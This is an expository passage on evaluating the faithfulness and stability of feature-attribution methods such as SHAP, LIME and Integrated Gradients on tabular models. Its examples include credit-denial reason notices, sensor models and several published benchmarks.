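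Shanklin and colleagues prove that this selection procedure is equivalent to a faithfulness test. The tester replaces random sets of the applicant's factors with the reference values, and correlates the fall in log-odds with the share of the notice's factors that each set contains. If the sets are drawn with KernelSHAP's weights, the notice with the highest correlation is always the one that names the largest Shapley contributions. A bank that selects factors this way would therefore learn nothing new from a perfect result on this test. The choice of comparisons needs defending, both in the reference used and in the treatment of factors that interact.

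### Compared with whom?

The official comment gives two acceptable ways to select reasons. The lender can choose the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average of applicants at or slightly above the passing score, or furthest below the average of all applicants. Shanklin and colleagues argue for a reference close to the passing score, because the notice has to explain why the lender refused the application instead of approving it. It should also show applicants where they fell short.

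By this standard, Nair and colleagues' example uses a poor reference, although their method would allow a better one. The reference sets each feature to its 75th percentile (after they reversed credit age so that higher values mean more risk), giving a risk of 1.6%, far below the 25% cutoff. The refused applicant differs from this reference by 3.24 units of log-odds but missed the cutoff by only 0.22. More than nine tenths of the difference that the Shapley values divide among the features is therefore the difference between a barely acceptable applicant and an excellent one.

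Staying close to the passing score does not settle the matter. Sudjianto and Burakov (2026), in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, simulated credit records and compared each refused applicant with 50 who had only just passed. (Sudjianto is also one of Nair's co-authors.) They chose the 50 either at random or for their similarity to the applicant, as judged by the model's decision trees. The leading reason changed for 32% of refused applicants. In the most striking case, the applicant had a recent serious late payment and was using 53% of their available revolving credit, such as credit cards:

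| | Random passing applicants | Similar passing applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Average use of revolving credit | 53% | 27% |
| Share with any late account | 54% | 100% |
| Contribution of late payments | 1.87 | 0.61 |
| Contribution of revolving credit | −0.07 | 1.14 |
| Total difference in log-odds | 1.76 | 1.75 |

The similar applicants had also paid late, so late payment explains less of the difference and credit use explains more. Errors in the model had a much smaller effect. The fitted model and the true formula behind the simulation gave the same leading reason for 93% of applicants when both used the same references.

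Both groups are near the passing score, but the comment's wording fits the random group better because it refers to the average of applicants in that range, not to a selection of similar ones. The comment also allows any other method whose results are "substantially similar" to those of its two examples. A lender that used similar applicants might struggle to show this similarity if a third of its leading reasons changed.

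### Factors that matter only together

The rules are much less helpful for interactions. Shanklin and colleagues imagine an applicant whose short credit history and high credit use together add 4 units to the log-odds, though neither adds anything alone. Late payments add 3 units and inquiries add 2.5, regardless of the other factors. The Shapley values are 2 for credit history, 2 for credit use, 3 for late payments and 2.5 for inquiries, so a notice with two reasons lists late payments and inquiries.

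Yet correcting either credit history or credit use alone would lower the log-odds by 4, more than correcting either factor named in the notice. If the recorded credit use were a mistake, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it. This matters because Congress wanted consumers to benefit from learning the specific reason for a refusal, according to the legislative history quoted in Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act*.

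Other tests would choose other notices:

| Factors named | Sum of Shapley values | Fall from correcting each one alone | Fall from correcting both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late payments, inquiries | **5.5** | 3 and 2.5 | 5.5 |
| Credit history, credit use | 4 | **4 and 4** | 4 |
| Credit history, late payments | 5 | 4 and 3 | **7** |

Ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone has the same weakness that ablation had with the two-sensor alarm. If either of two bad factors is enough to trigger a penalty, correcting only one doesn't remove it, so neither gets any credit for the penalty. Shanklin and colleagues therefore leave the question open. Shapley values are suitable if a "principal reason" is a factor with a large share of responsibility for the difference, but Regulation B doesn't define it that way, and the notice doesn't include shares.

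The "substantially similar" clause doesn't settle it either. The comment's examples assume that each factor has its own score, as on a scorecard where the lender adds up points. In that case, all three columns of the table would favour the same factors, and the average Shapley contribution against near-passing applicants would equal the shortfall that the comment describes. When factors interact, they have no separate scores to compare with an average until someone decides how to divide the joint effect. The lender in this example could avoid that decision by naming all four factors, but a model with twenty would still require a choice.

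## When should an explanation change, and when should it stay the same?

Faithfulness tests compare an explanation with the model's outputs. Other tests compare the explanations for two similar inputs, from two runs of the same software, or for two versions of a model. Neither kind of test needs correct scores, but for the second kind the tester has to know whether the explanation should have changed.

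### Three measures of stability

With sensor data, people usually expect the explanation to stay the same. An accelerometer lying still on a table returns slightly different numbers every second, and *Metrics and Evaluations of Time Series Explanations* (Fouladgar, Alirezaie and Främling, 2022) stresses that real sensor data are usually noisy. If harmless noise moves the highest attribution score from one channel to another, an engineer doesn't know which part to inspect.

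Max-sensitivity is one of three measures of such changes. As before, φ(x) is the attribution at input x, and y is any input within a radius r of x:

- max-sensitivity = max ‖φ(y) − φ(x)‖
- average sensitivity = mean of ‖φ(y) − φ(x)‖
- local Lipschitz estimate = max ‖φ(y) − φ(x)‖ / ‖y − x‖

Lower values mean more stable explanations. Bhatt and colleagues define the average version and count only neighbours that get the same model output. *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods* (Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola, 2018) proposes the Lipschitz estimate, which divides the change in the explanation by the distance between the inputs and so distinguishes a sudden jump from a gradual drift. This estimate can grow without limit at a jump, whereas max-sensitivity stays finite as long as the attribution scores do.

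For example, suppose that each of the pump's readings, (1, 2, 3), can move by up to 0.1. The gradient is (2 + t, v, 0), so two of its scores can change by up to 0.1 each. The gradient's max-sensitivity is 0.14, its average sensitivity is 0.08 if all movements are equally likely, and its Lipschitz estimate is 1. The Shapley values have a max-sensitivity of 0.39, so they look less stable than the gradient. But Yeh and colleagues scale every explanation to length 1 before comparing methods. After scaling, max-sensitivity is 0.03 for the gradient and 0.01 for the Shapley values, so the Shapley values look more stable.

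Fouladgar and colleagues' results show why scaling matters. They explained a network that recognises emotional states from three-second windows of wearable-sensor signals, such as heart activity, breathing and skin temperature. On one dataset, max-sensitivity averaged about 12.5 for SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, and less than 1 for Integrated Gradients and LIME. SmoothGrad's attribution scores were also much larger, which the researchers suggest may explain the gap.

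### How far should the input move?

Yeh and colleagues estimate max-sensitivity from 50 random neighbours, with every feature within 0.1 of its original value. Random neighbours can easily miss the worst case. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola instead use a search program that chooses each new neighbour based on earlier results. They allowed it 200 trials for most methods but only 40 for LIME and SHAP, which are slower. A shorter search tends to find a smaller maximum, so LIME and SHAP probably look more stable than they would have with 200 trials.

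A single radius also assumes that every feature is equally noisy. If temperatures in the data have a standard deviation of 10 degrees and the thermometer is accurate to half a degree, the noise is 0.05 standard deviations. For a cheap vibration sensor it might be 0.5, and for a correctly recorded age it is zero. It makes more sense to shift each reading by the known error of its instrument. Using one radius on unstandardised data is worse, because a change of 0.1 degrees is not comparable to a change of 0.1 pascals.

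Very small changes make no sense for categories and counts, since a person cannot have 0.1 of a missed payment. For a dataset of mostly categorical criminal records, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola compared each person only with similar people among about 600 real test records. This avoids impossible records but can miss unstable explanations for people with no close neighbours in the test records.

### When a jump is correct

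A constant explanation is worthless even though it is perfectly stable. An unstable explanation can be correct, for example when the model switches from one feature to another. Suppose a model for a factory machine returns the temperature reading when the load is below 0.5 and the vibration reading otherwise. If temperature and vibration both read 1, the output is 1 on both sides of the threshold. In the order load, temperature, vibration, the gradient is (0, 1, 0) at a load of 0.49 and (0, 0, 1) at 0.51. Ablation from a baseline of zero gives the same scores. The Lipschitz estimate is at least 70, but both explanations are correct, and an explanation that stayed the same would be wrong on at least one side.

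Comparing only neighbours with equal outputs doesn't help here, because the output never changes. In *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations*, Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues (2022) argue that explanations should differ where the model's behaviour differs, even if the predicted class is the same. They divide the percentage change in the explanation by the change in the input, in the model's output, or in the network's internal values. Only dividing by the change in internal values could justify the jump at a load of 0.5, and this requires a neural network whose internal values the tester can access. Percentage changes also exaggerate movements in tiny scores, so a rise from 0.001 to 0.01 counts as 900%.

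Yeh and colleagues prove that too much instability does rule out faithfulness. Let A be the largest average change in the fall in output that the scores predict, as the input moves within the radius. Let B and B′ be the largest average changes in the model's actual output, before and after the test's perturbation. If A is larger than B + B′, then somewhere within the radius the infidelity is at least

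((A − B − B′) / 2)².

The factory model shows why B′ matters. Suppose the test resets temperature to zero. The predicted fall changes from 1 to 0 as the load crosses 0.5, so A = 1. The original output stays at 1, so B = 0. But after the reset, the output is 0 below the threshold and 1 above it, so B′ = 1. The bound is zero, so the jump is not evidence against the explanation.

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola think an explanation's purpose determines whether it should be stable when the model is not. Someone debugging a model needs to see every influence on the output, including noise. Someone who wants to understand the process being modelled may prefer an explanation that includes only the stable influences, which makes it more stable than the model. Only the explanation that includes every influence is faithful in the sense used here.

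### Where does the instability come from?

An explanation can change because the model responds differently at the new input, because LIME or KernelSHAP drew different random samples, or because of how the method calculates its scores. Three steps can separate these causes:

1. Explain the same unchanged input many times. Any differences come from random sampling.
2. Increase the number of samples until those differences are small. Then move the input by a realistic measurement error and explain it again.
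3. At both inputs, measure the output changes that the scores are supposed to describe. If these changed as the scores did, the model caused the difference. If they barely changed, the method did.

In *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability*, Conti, Parafita and Brando (2026) developed a measure of how much of a feature ranking to trust. They explained each of 50 inputs from four tabular datasets 50 times and compared the spread of scores for each pair of features. The distance between two spreads is 0 if they coincide and 1 if they never overlap. For two bell curves of equal width whose centres are two standard deviations apart, it is 0.81. The measure is the largest k for which every pair among the top k features is separated by more than a chosen distance. A user who gets k = 3 can rely on the order of the top three features but not on which feature comes fourth.

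This describes the reliability of a single run. An average over 50 runs can give a reliable order even if the individual runs overlap. Repeatability also doesn't show that the scores are correct. On two of the datasets, SHAP's scores were practically identical in every run, but a constant explanation's scores would be too. Fixing the random seed makes every run identical without improving the estimate.

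LIME's bins are an example of instability from the method. A small change can move a reading into the next bin and alter its score, even if the model is a straight line. The sampling width matters as well. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) proves a limit on the Lipschitz constant of SmoothGrad and C-LIME, a variant of LIME:

L = (largest gradient of the model) / 2σ,

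where σ is the width of the sampling. A steeper model or narrower sampling allows less stable explanations. The number of features doesn't enter the formula.

### Does smoothing help?

One remedy is to average the explanations of many nearby inputs, as SmoothGrad does with gradients. Yeh and colleagues illustrate this with a function of two numbers, a and b, that stays within 0.5 of their average but changes only with a in some regions and only with b in others. At (20, 11.9) its value is 16 and its gradient is (1, 0), while at (20, 12.1) its value is 16.1 and its gradient is (0, 1). Averaging the gradient over a wide area gives about (0.5, 0.5), which is more stable and better predicts the effect of any large change.

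The max-sensitivity of a smoothed explanation is provably no higher than the average max-sensitivity of the original explanations around the input. Smoothing therefore usually makes an explanation more stable, but it may make a stable explanation less stable if explanations for nearby inputs are unstable.

The result for infidelity needs stronger conditions:

infidelity after smoothing ≤ C₂ / (1 − 2√C₁) × average infidelity nearby before smoothing.

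C₁ is small if the model responds to the test's perturbations in much the same way throughout the neighbourhood, compared with the size of the explanations' errors. C₂ lies between 0 and 1, and is small if those errors point in different directions and cancel out. The theorem guarantees that infidelity will not exceed the earlier neighbourhood average only if C₂ is at most 1 − 2√C₁. With C₁ = 0.04, for instance, C₂ must be 0.6 or less. (The theorem as printed allows C₁ up to 1/√2, but that is too generous, because the bound breaks down once C₁ reaches ¼.)

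In an experiment by Yeh and colleagues on handwritten digits, smoothing the gradient reduced its max-sensitivity from 0.86 to 0.23 and its infidelity from 4.12 to 1.84. As they widened the smoothing further, max-sensitivity kept falling, but infidelity eventually rose again. Subhash and colleagues also warn that smoothing can drastically reduce faithfulness.

In the factory model, averaging the gradient over loads within 0.1 of 0.49 gives temperature a score of 0.55 and vibration 0.45, although the model does not use vibration at a load of 0.49. These smoothed scores would be reasonable if the load sensor were only accurate to 0.1, because nobody would then know which side of the threshold the true load was on. Even then, they would misdescribe how the model used the load value it received.

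### Random weights and random labels

Some tests require the explanation to change. Adebayo and colleagues compared explanations of a trained network with explanations produced after randomising its weights one layer after another, starting nearest the output. They also trained networks on data with shuffled labels. These networks memorised more than 95% of the training labels but could only guess on new data, so a method that explains what a network has learned should give different results for them than for networks trained on the true labels. Shuffling labels also works for tree ensembles, which have no weights to randomise.

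The gradient and Grad-CAM passed both tests. Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative values as it passes gradients back through the network, failed. For Integrated Gradients and input times gradient, when the comparison kept the signs of the scores, the rank correlation with the original explanation fell to about zero almost as soon as randomisation began, but when it ignored the signs, much of the similarity remained. This is because both methods multiply by the input, which stays the same. In tabular data, these methods give a feature at its baseline a score of zero whatever the weights are, so we should expect some similarity.

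Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) object to using the randomisation test to rank methods in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*. Random noise gets an excellent result because two noise maps have nothing in common, so the test favours noisy methods over steady ones. In their comparison, Guided Backpropagation did worse than the gradient on the randomisation test but clearly better when they blurred parts of the image and measured the effect on the model's output.

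They also point out that randomising the later layers leaves the earlier ones intact. If the early layers don't respond to an input, no later layer can use it, so a faithful explanation should give it a score near zero both before and after the randomisation. Some networks also have connections that bypass individual layers, so randomising one layer may barely affect the output.

The result also depends on the task. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) repeated the test on images with several objects, only one of which determined the label, and both Guided Backpropagation and the plain gradient passed. Passing therefore shows much less than failing, so the test is best used to reject methods. If a method's signed scores stay the same after full randomisation, on a task where the model's behaviour has clearly changed, the method cannot be explaining what the model learned.

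Tan's *Evaluating Sensitivity Consistency of Explanations* proposes a graded version for images. It masks random groups of pixels or weights and checks whether the groups that affect the prediction most also affect the explanation most. This answers the objection about layers that barely matter. But it would count the correct jump in the factory model as a fault, because the explanation changes while the prediction does not.

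### A shift that the model cancels

In other tests, the explanation should stay the same. *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (2017) adds a constant to every input and uses a model that cancels it, so every prediction is unchanged. Several methods still give different scores.

Suppose new software adds 10 to each of the pump's standardised readings, and the model subtracts 10 before applying its formula. Today's pump now reads (11, 12, 13) and still scores 4:

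| Method | Original readings | Shifted readings |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | (4, 1, 0) | (4, 1, 0) |
| Input times gradient, baseline of zero | (4, 2, 0) | (44, 12, 0) |
| Integrated Gradients, baseline of zero | (3, 1, 0) | (−22, −54, 0) |
| Integrated Gradients, baseline shifted with the data | (3, 1, 0) | (3, 1, 0) |

The negative scores are correct relative to the baseline used. A reading of zero in the new software corresponds to −10 in the old one, and the formula returns 80 for a pump with all readings at −10. The mistake, as with Celsius and Fahrenheit, was failing to convert the baseline along with the data.

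Constant shifts are common in sensor data. For example, gravity adds a constant to one axis of a stationary accelerometer, and amplifiers often add a fixed voltage. Subtracting each channel's mean before training removes these shifts. *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* recommends this normalisation but warns that it does not protect against every transformation.

### Equally accurate models

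Software engineers call this kind of check a metamorphic test. It is useful when nobody knows the correct output but the tester knows how two outputs should be related. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (Spieker, Betten and Gotlieb, 2026) applies five such relations to explanations of models from a Rashomon set, which is a group of models that are about equally accurate.

They trained 85 models on each of two tables. One contains 20,640 records of Californian house values with 8 features, and the other contains quality ratings of 1,599 red wines with 11 chemical measurements. They kept every model whose mean squared error was within 15% of the best, which left 16 models for houses and 27 for wines, all based on decision trees. They then explained 50 test inputs with SHAP and LIME, and shifted one feature at a time. The table shows how often each relation failed:

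| Relation | Houses, SHAP | Houses, LIME | Wines, SHAP | Wines, LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shifting the top-scored feature moves the prediction more than shifting the bottom one | 6% | 6% | 26% | 20% |
| If two models share a top feature, shifting it moves both predictions in the same direction | 1% | 2% | 14% | 14% |
| If two models have different top features, each responds more to its own | 76% | 72% | 66% | Too few cases |
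| Shifting a low-scored feature barely affects the prediction or the explanation | 33% | 30% | 28% | 26% |
| The effects of shifting the top two features have the same ratio as their scores | 51% | 33% | 70% | 69% |

The scores did contain information about the models. Across all features, the rank correlation between the scores and the effects of the shifts was 0.63 for SHAP and 0.71 for LIME on the house data, and about 0.3 for both methods on the wine data. For random scores, it was roughly zero.

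Spieker and colleagues caution that a failed relation doesn't necessarily mean the explanation is faulty. Exact Shapley values can fail these tests even for a simple linear model. For example, if f = 5a + b, with a = 0.1, b = 2 and both features averaging 0, the Shapley values are 0.5 for a and 2 for b, so b ranks first. But shifting a by 0.1 changes the output by 0.5, while shifting b by the same amount changes it by only 0.1. PGI had the same weakness because it also measures the response to small changes, which Shapley values don't describe. This mismatch may partly explain the high failure rates for ratios.

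The same problem weakens Spieker and colleagues' conclusion about models that disagree. The relation for different top features usually failed, so they suggest that differences between explanations often come from the method rather than the models. But the mismatch between Shapley values and small shifts could account for some of the failures, and only 10% to 12% of comparisons under SHAP involved different top features.

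Equally accurate models can also warrant different explanations. With the two sensors that always agree, for example, one model may use the first and another the second. Their predictions will match on all real data, but faithful interventional scores will be completely different. LIME gave different top features in almost none of the comparisons between wine models. Spieker and colleagues leave open whether one measurement really dominates all 27 models or whether LIME hides differences between them. Testing LIME on models deliberately trained to rely on different features would help settle this.

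## Which methods are most faithful on tabular data?

Methods based on Shapley values rank near the top in many comparisons on tabular data and near the bottom in a few. LIME's results vary even more. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in what each benchmark counts as a correct score and in the settings testers chose for each method.

Most applied work does not address this question. In *Privacy-preserving ground-truth data for evaluating additive feature attribution in regression models*, Islam, Weber and colleagues (2025) cite a review which found that 81% of papers describing a machine-learning application as explainable did not measure the quality of its explanations.

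### Tables with a known answer

An experimenter who generates the data or builds the model can work out the correct attribution scores, known as the ground truth, and compare each method's scores with them.

XAI-Bench, a library by Liu and colleagues, generates artificial tables for this purpose. In their main experiments, the features follow bell curves with a chosen correlation between every pair, and a formula such as a weighted sum gives the label. Because they know the distribution, they can calculate exactly what some features imply about the others. If two standardised features have a correlation of 0.5, for example, a value of 2 for one implies an average of 1 for the other. They can then compute a trained model's conditional Shapley values, which people can only approximate on real data.

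The results below are for a neural network trained on a nonlinear but additive rule, with ρ = 0.5. MAPLE combines a local linear model with training examples, and breakDown adds features one at a time in a greedy order.

| Method | Correlation with true Shapley values (high is better) | Correlation with effects of single removals (high is better) | Infidelity (low is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| shapr | **0.930** | **0.799** | 0.036 |
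| SHAP | 0.810 | 0.651 | 0.050 |
| LIME | 0.711 | 0.524 | 0.053 |
| MAPLE | 0.530 | 0.478 | **0.019** |
| breakDown | −0.127 | 0.110 | 0.126 |
| Random scores | 0.004 | 0.002 | 0.114 |

The shapr package has an advantage in the first column because it estimates conditional Shapley values. SHAP treats the features as independent, so some of its shortfall comes from using a different definition of Shapley values, not from error. MAPLE has the lowest infidelity despite weaker results in the other columns.

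Correlation between features also strongly affects measured faithfulness. With independent features and a linear rule, most methods' scores correlated above 0.9 with the effects of removing single features. When the correlation between features (ρ) rose to 0.99, LIME's result on this measure fell by up to 90%. Part of that fall may come from the test, which fills in a removed feature from the others. Removing a near-duplicate feature therefore changes its value only by the small gap between its actual and predicted values. That gap has little to do with the feature's distance from its average, which interventional scores reflect.

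Alkhonini and Fkih (2026) tested five methods on XAI-Bench and found that correlation affected the quality of explanations more than the choice of method did. MAPLE beat the Shapley-based methods when correlation was high. All the methods, especially LIME, did worse as the number of features grew.

### Did the model learn the intended rule?

Many benchmarks take the correct scores from the formula that produced the labels, not from the trained model. Agarwal and colleagues illustrate the risk with four features, A, B, C and D. The labels depend only on A and B, but A is correlated with C, and B with D. A model could therefore rely on C and D and still be very accurate. A faithful explanation would then name C and D, and the tester would mark it wrong. *The Blame Problem in Evaluating Local Explanations, and How to Tackle it* (2023) is named after this kind of ambiguity, where either the explanation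 method or the model could be responsible when an explanation differs from the expected answer.

OpenXAI, the benchmark by Agarwal and colleagues, includes a data generator designed to avoid this. It creates independent features in well-separated clusters and gives each cluster its own set of influential features. Agarwal and colleagues prove that the most accurate possible model of such data would use the intended features. But ordinary trained models are less accurate than that, so the proof doesn't guarantee that they use those features.

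A simpler way to test faithfulness is to explain a model whose workings are visible, such as logistic regression. Agarwal and colleagues treated its coefficients as the correct attribution scores. On a credit dataset with 23 features, the rank correlation with those coefficients was 1.000 for the gradient, 0.946 for LIME and 0.291 for SHAP.

SHAP's low figure doesn't show that it misdescribed the model, because Shapley values also depend on how far each feature is from its average. A feature with a large coefficient but an average value gets a score of zero. Barr and colleagues used each feature's value times its coefficient as the ground truth, so they would have penalized the gradient instead.

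Integrated Gradients also scored 1.000 on the credit data. For this model, it should have ranked the features much as input times gradient did, but input times gradient scored 0.291. The software presumably left out the final multiplication by the distance from the baseline. The same method name can therefore refer to different calculations in different benchmarks.

*A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) objects that many earlier tabular benchmarks use one set of feature importances for the whole model, which is unsuitable for judging explanations of single rows. It proposes changing each feature of a row and measuring the effect on the output. This gives each row its own reference importances, but it is likely to favour ablation, which makes a similar calculation.

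### Networks built by hand

Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025), in *XAI-Units*, set the weights of small neural networks by hand so that they would know what each one computed. Each network imitates one kind of behaviour, much as a software engineer tests one function at a time. In the conflict test, one feature can cancel another. A hospital model, for example, might treat a normal temperature as reassuring unless the patient has just taken a drug that lowers fever.

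The table gives the mean squared error against the correct scores, averaged over five trials. Shapley sampling estimates Shapley values by averaging over random orders of the features.

| Method | Weighted sum | Conflict | Interaction | All features must be true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input times gradient | 0.000 | 0.175 | **0.000** | 0.094 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.000 | 0.175 | **0.000** | **0.000** |
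| Shapley sampling | 0.000 | **0.055** | 0.073 | 0.010 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.000 | 0.470 | 0.128 | 0.355 |
| LIME (unpenalised linear fit) | 0.000 | 0.179 | 0.099 | 0.064 |

All the methods get the weighted sum right. In the conflict test, the cancelling feature pushes units into a flat region where the gradient is zero, so gradient methods give both features a score of zero. Integrated Gradients did better on a trained network, with an error of 0.060. Lee and colleagues suggest that training spreads the cancellation over many units, so fewer gradients fall to zero.

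KernelSHAP's errors are more surprising because it estimates the same values as Shapley sampling. Most of the gap between 0.470 and 0.055 must therefore come from poor estimation, which more samples would reduce.

Even in a hand-built network, there is more than one way to divide a joint effect among features. Lee and colleagues derived the correct scores by resetting features to a baseline, usually zero. Part of Shapley sampling's error in the interaction test may come from dividing the effect differently.

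The tests also exposed a fault in Captum, a widely used library of attribution methods. One network had inputs with no effect on its predictions, and Captum's version of DeepLIFT had an error of 62.9 on a measure that penalises attributing importance to such inputs. The error fell to zero when Lee and colleagues applied the method to the network's raw class scores and added a missing normalisation step, so it came from how DeepLIFT was implemented and applied rather than from the method itself.

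### Features that are true or false

Boolean functions, which return true or false, provide categorical data for which the relevant features are known. The University of Würzburg's *XAI Evaluation Datasets* contain every combination of 12 true-or-false features exactly once, for 4,096 rows in total. The label depends on only the first few features. In one table, for example, the label is true if exactly one of the first two features is true. A separate column lists the relevant features for each row.

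A network that classifies all 4,096 rows correctly computes the intended function on every valid input, so it can't have learned a correlated substitute. (Its output at in-between values such as 0.5, which Integrated Gradients uses, could still be almost anything.) Even so, the researchers found that explaining such networks was not trivial for the methods they tested.

It isn't always obvious which features are relevant. When a and b are both true, changing either one alone leaves "a or b" true, just as resetting either sensor alone changed nothing in the two-sensor alarm. Armoni-Friedmann, Chockler and Kelly (2025), in *Evaluation of Black-Box XAI Approaches for Predictors of Values of Boolean Formulae*, define importance through actual causality, a theory of what caused a particular outcome that covers cases where either of two causes would have been enough. They report that their own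 tool, B-ReX, did better than other methods that only use a model's outputs.

### Three artificial tasks with many useless features

Katakam compared five methods on three artificial tasks, each with 5,000 rows, 20 features and three classes. Only the first five or six features affect the labels. Each class has a score, and the label is the class with the highest score after the addition of some noise. In the linear task, the scores are weighted sums. The sparse nonlinear task uses sines, squares and a product. The interaction task relies mainly on products:

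s₀ = x₀x₁ + x₂, s₁ = x₃x₄ + x₅, s₂ = x₀x₃ + x₁x₄.

Katakam trained a neural network on each task, explained its correct predictions on test data, and repeated everything with four random seeds. The table gives the average rank correlation with the correct scores.

| Method | Linear | Sparse nonlinear | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGOP-IxG | **0.707** | **0.516** | **0.534** |
| LIME | 0.696 | 0.358 | 0.230 |
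| SHAP | 0.642 | 0.511 | 0.466 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.559 | 0.403 | 0.432 |
| Input times gradient | 0.521 | 0.400 | 0.431 |

AGOP-IxG is Katakam's own method. It is input times gradient with a filter that uses gradients from all the training data to suppress directions in which the model's output rarely changes. Its lead over LIME on the linear task and over SHAP on the sparse one is too small to matter, but it clearly leads on the interaction task.

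LIME drops from 0.696 in the linear task to 0.230 in the interaction task, which fits its design, since a linear model can match a weighted sum but not a product. SHAP falls much less. Both declines are partly due to how rank correlation treats ties. In the linear task, the correct score is zero for 15 of the 20 features, so a method that gives those features unequal scores, however small, can reach at most 0.76. In the interaction task, the maximum is between about 0.62 and 0.70 if the correct scores depend only on the predicted class. As a share of these maximums, LIME falls from 91% to about a third, and SHAP from 84% to between 67% and 75%.

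The linear scores are also a weak measure of how well a method orders the useful features. A method that put all five at the top in random order would score 0.74 on average, almost as much as the correct order. A high linear score mainly means the method separated useful features from useless ones.

The two nonlinear tasks have a more serious problem, because their "correct" scores are input times gradient, computed on the formula. As with the pump, this counts an interaction in full for each feature involved, while Shapley values divide it among them. For example, if x₀x₁ is 1.5 and x₂ is 1, the benchmark ranks x₀ and x₁ above x₂. The Shapley values are 0.75, 0.75 and 1, which reverses the order, so SHAP scores lower for a different but defensible answer.

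Yet plain input times gradient, which makes the same calculation on the network, scored only 0.431 on the interaction task. It would have scored close to 1 if the network had matched the formula, so that mismatch accounts for most of the shortfall. The networks fitted all of their training labels, including the noisy ones, so they had probably learned to respond to some useless features. A faithful explanation should include those responses, but AGOP-IxG's filter tends to remove them. AGOP-IxG may therefore score higher because it recovers the formula better rather than because it describes the network better.

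Katakam also ran ROAR, which removes the top features and retrains the model, on two real tabular datasets, Adult (income) and Credit (credit-card default). The methods' results differed little. Averaged over the shares of features removed, accuracy ranged across methods from 78.8% to 80.1% on Adult and from 74.9% to 76.7% on Credit. AGOP-IxG came last on Adult and third on Credit.

Katakam concludes that all five methods find comparably important features in these tables. The comparison did not include a random ranking, however, so ROAR may have been unable to distinguish good rankings from bad ones. Differences were especially unlikely to show on the Credit data. About 78% of the customers did not default, so the original network, with an accuracy of 77.4%, did no better than always predicting "no default".

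### Thirty-two real datasets

Pereira and colleagues used much more real data, training logistic regression, random forest and XGBoost (another tree ensemble) on 32 datasets with 4 to 1,776 features. They explained up to five rows per class that all three models classified correctly, and up to five that all three got wrong.

The paper groups its results by the models' predictive performance, and the table in this section gives the range of the group averages. Higher faithfulness estimates are better in this table, but the paper's own table reverses the sign so that lower is better.

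| Method | Faithfulness estimate (high is better) | Average sensitivity (low is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Feature ablation | 0.79 to 0.99 | 0.02 to 0.64 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.21 to 0.57 | 0.89 to 1.46 |
| LIME | −0.10 to 0.50 | 0.12 to 0.45 |

Ablation leads mostly because the test makes almost the same calculation as ablation does, which Pereira and colleagues acknowledge. Sarpong and Commey describe a similar problem with using completeness as a test, since methods designed to satisfy it pass automatically.

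Pereira and colleagues regard a deletion test, which they call selectivity, as a fairer comparison with ablation. The test hardly separated the methods, whose three averages were within about 0.04 of one another in every group.

LIME's low faithfulness is probably due largely to its settings. Pereira and colleagues used a kernel width of 0.1, which brings LIME's scores closer to the gradient, and two of their three kinds of model were tree ensembles, whose gradient is almost always zero.

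Even for logistic regression, the test may have compared different quantities. LIME's scores appear to have been slopes, while the test measures the effect of resetting a feature to a baseline. Suppose a feature has a positive slope but a below-average value. Resetting it to the average raises the output, so its score under the test should be negative. Perfectly accurate slopes could therefore get a result near zero. The reverse happened in OpenXAI, where the slopes were the correct answer and SHAP did badly.

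KernelSHAP's average sensitivity probably includes a good deal of sampling noise, because it used only 200 samples per explanation. That is too few to determine a unique set of scores for a table with 1,776 features, and it will give noisy scores for many smaller tables. LIME was far more stable than KernelSHAP. It had the lowest max-sensitivity in every group, but ablation had a lower average sensitivity than LIME in half of the groups.

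Readers should treat those max-sensitivity figures with care. For correctly classified rows in the group with the best models, LIME's average sensitivity was 0.374, but its mean max-sensitivity was 0.344. The largest of a set of changes can't be smaller than their average, so the two measures must be based on different perturbations or calculations.

Pereira and colleagues found only a weak relationship between how well the models predicted and how well their explanations did on the tests. They suggest that the dataset's complexity matters more.

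### What changes with better estimates?

Sithakoul, Meftah and Feutry (2024), in *BEExAI*, got much better results for Shapley values on about 50 real datasets. They explained the predictions of neural networks and XGBoost models for 1,000 rows from each dataset, using five random seeds. On four faithfulness tests with neural networks, Shapley sampling ranked first for more than 59% of the datasets, and no other method did so for more than 12%. With XGBoost, it was also the most stable method for 62% of the datasets.

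Counting how often each method ranks first can make small differences look large. On a dataset of diamond prices, Shapley sampling scored 0.110 on comprehensiveness for the neural network, and Integrated Gradients scored 0.105. Differences in faithfulness correlation on the same network were larger, with scores of 0.884 for Shapley sampling, 0.773 for KernelSHAP and 0.728 for LIME. KernelSHAP again did worse than another method of estimating Shapley values, and LIME did far better than in Pereira and colleagues' tests. Neither set of results justifies a general conclusion about "SHAP" or "LIME".

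The most consistent finding across these studies is that most methods recover the effects of independent features when a model adds them up, provided that the tester doesn't compare slopes with contributions. Interactions and correlations make the methods disagree. Interactions hurt LIME most in Katakam's tasks, but LIME had a smaller error than KernelSHAP in the interaction test by Lee and colleagues, so this pattern depends on the settings.

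Shapley sampling is a reasonable first choice for dividing a prediction among the features, if the model is fast enough to run many times. For tree ensembles, TreeSHAP avoids the sampling noise. Ablation is better for predicting the effect of resetting one feature. No method is safe to use without checking. In *Compare-xAI*, Belaid, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2022) applied more than 20 tests to more than 16 methods with their default settings, and no method passed them all.

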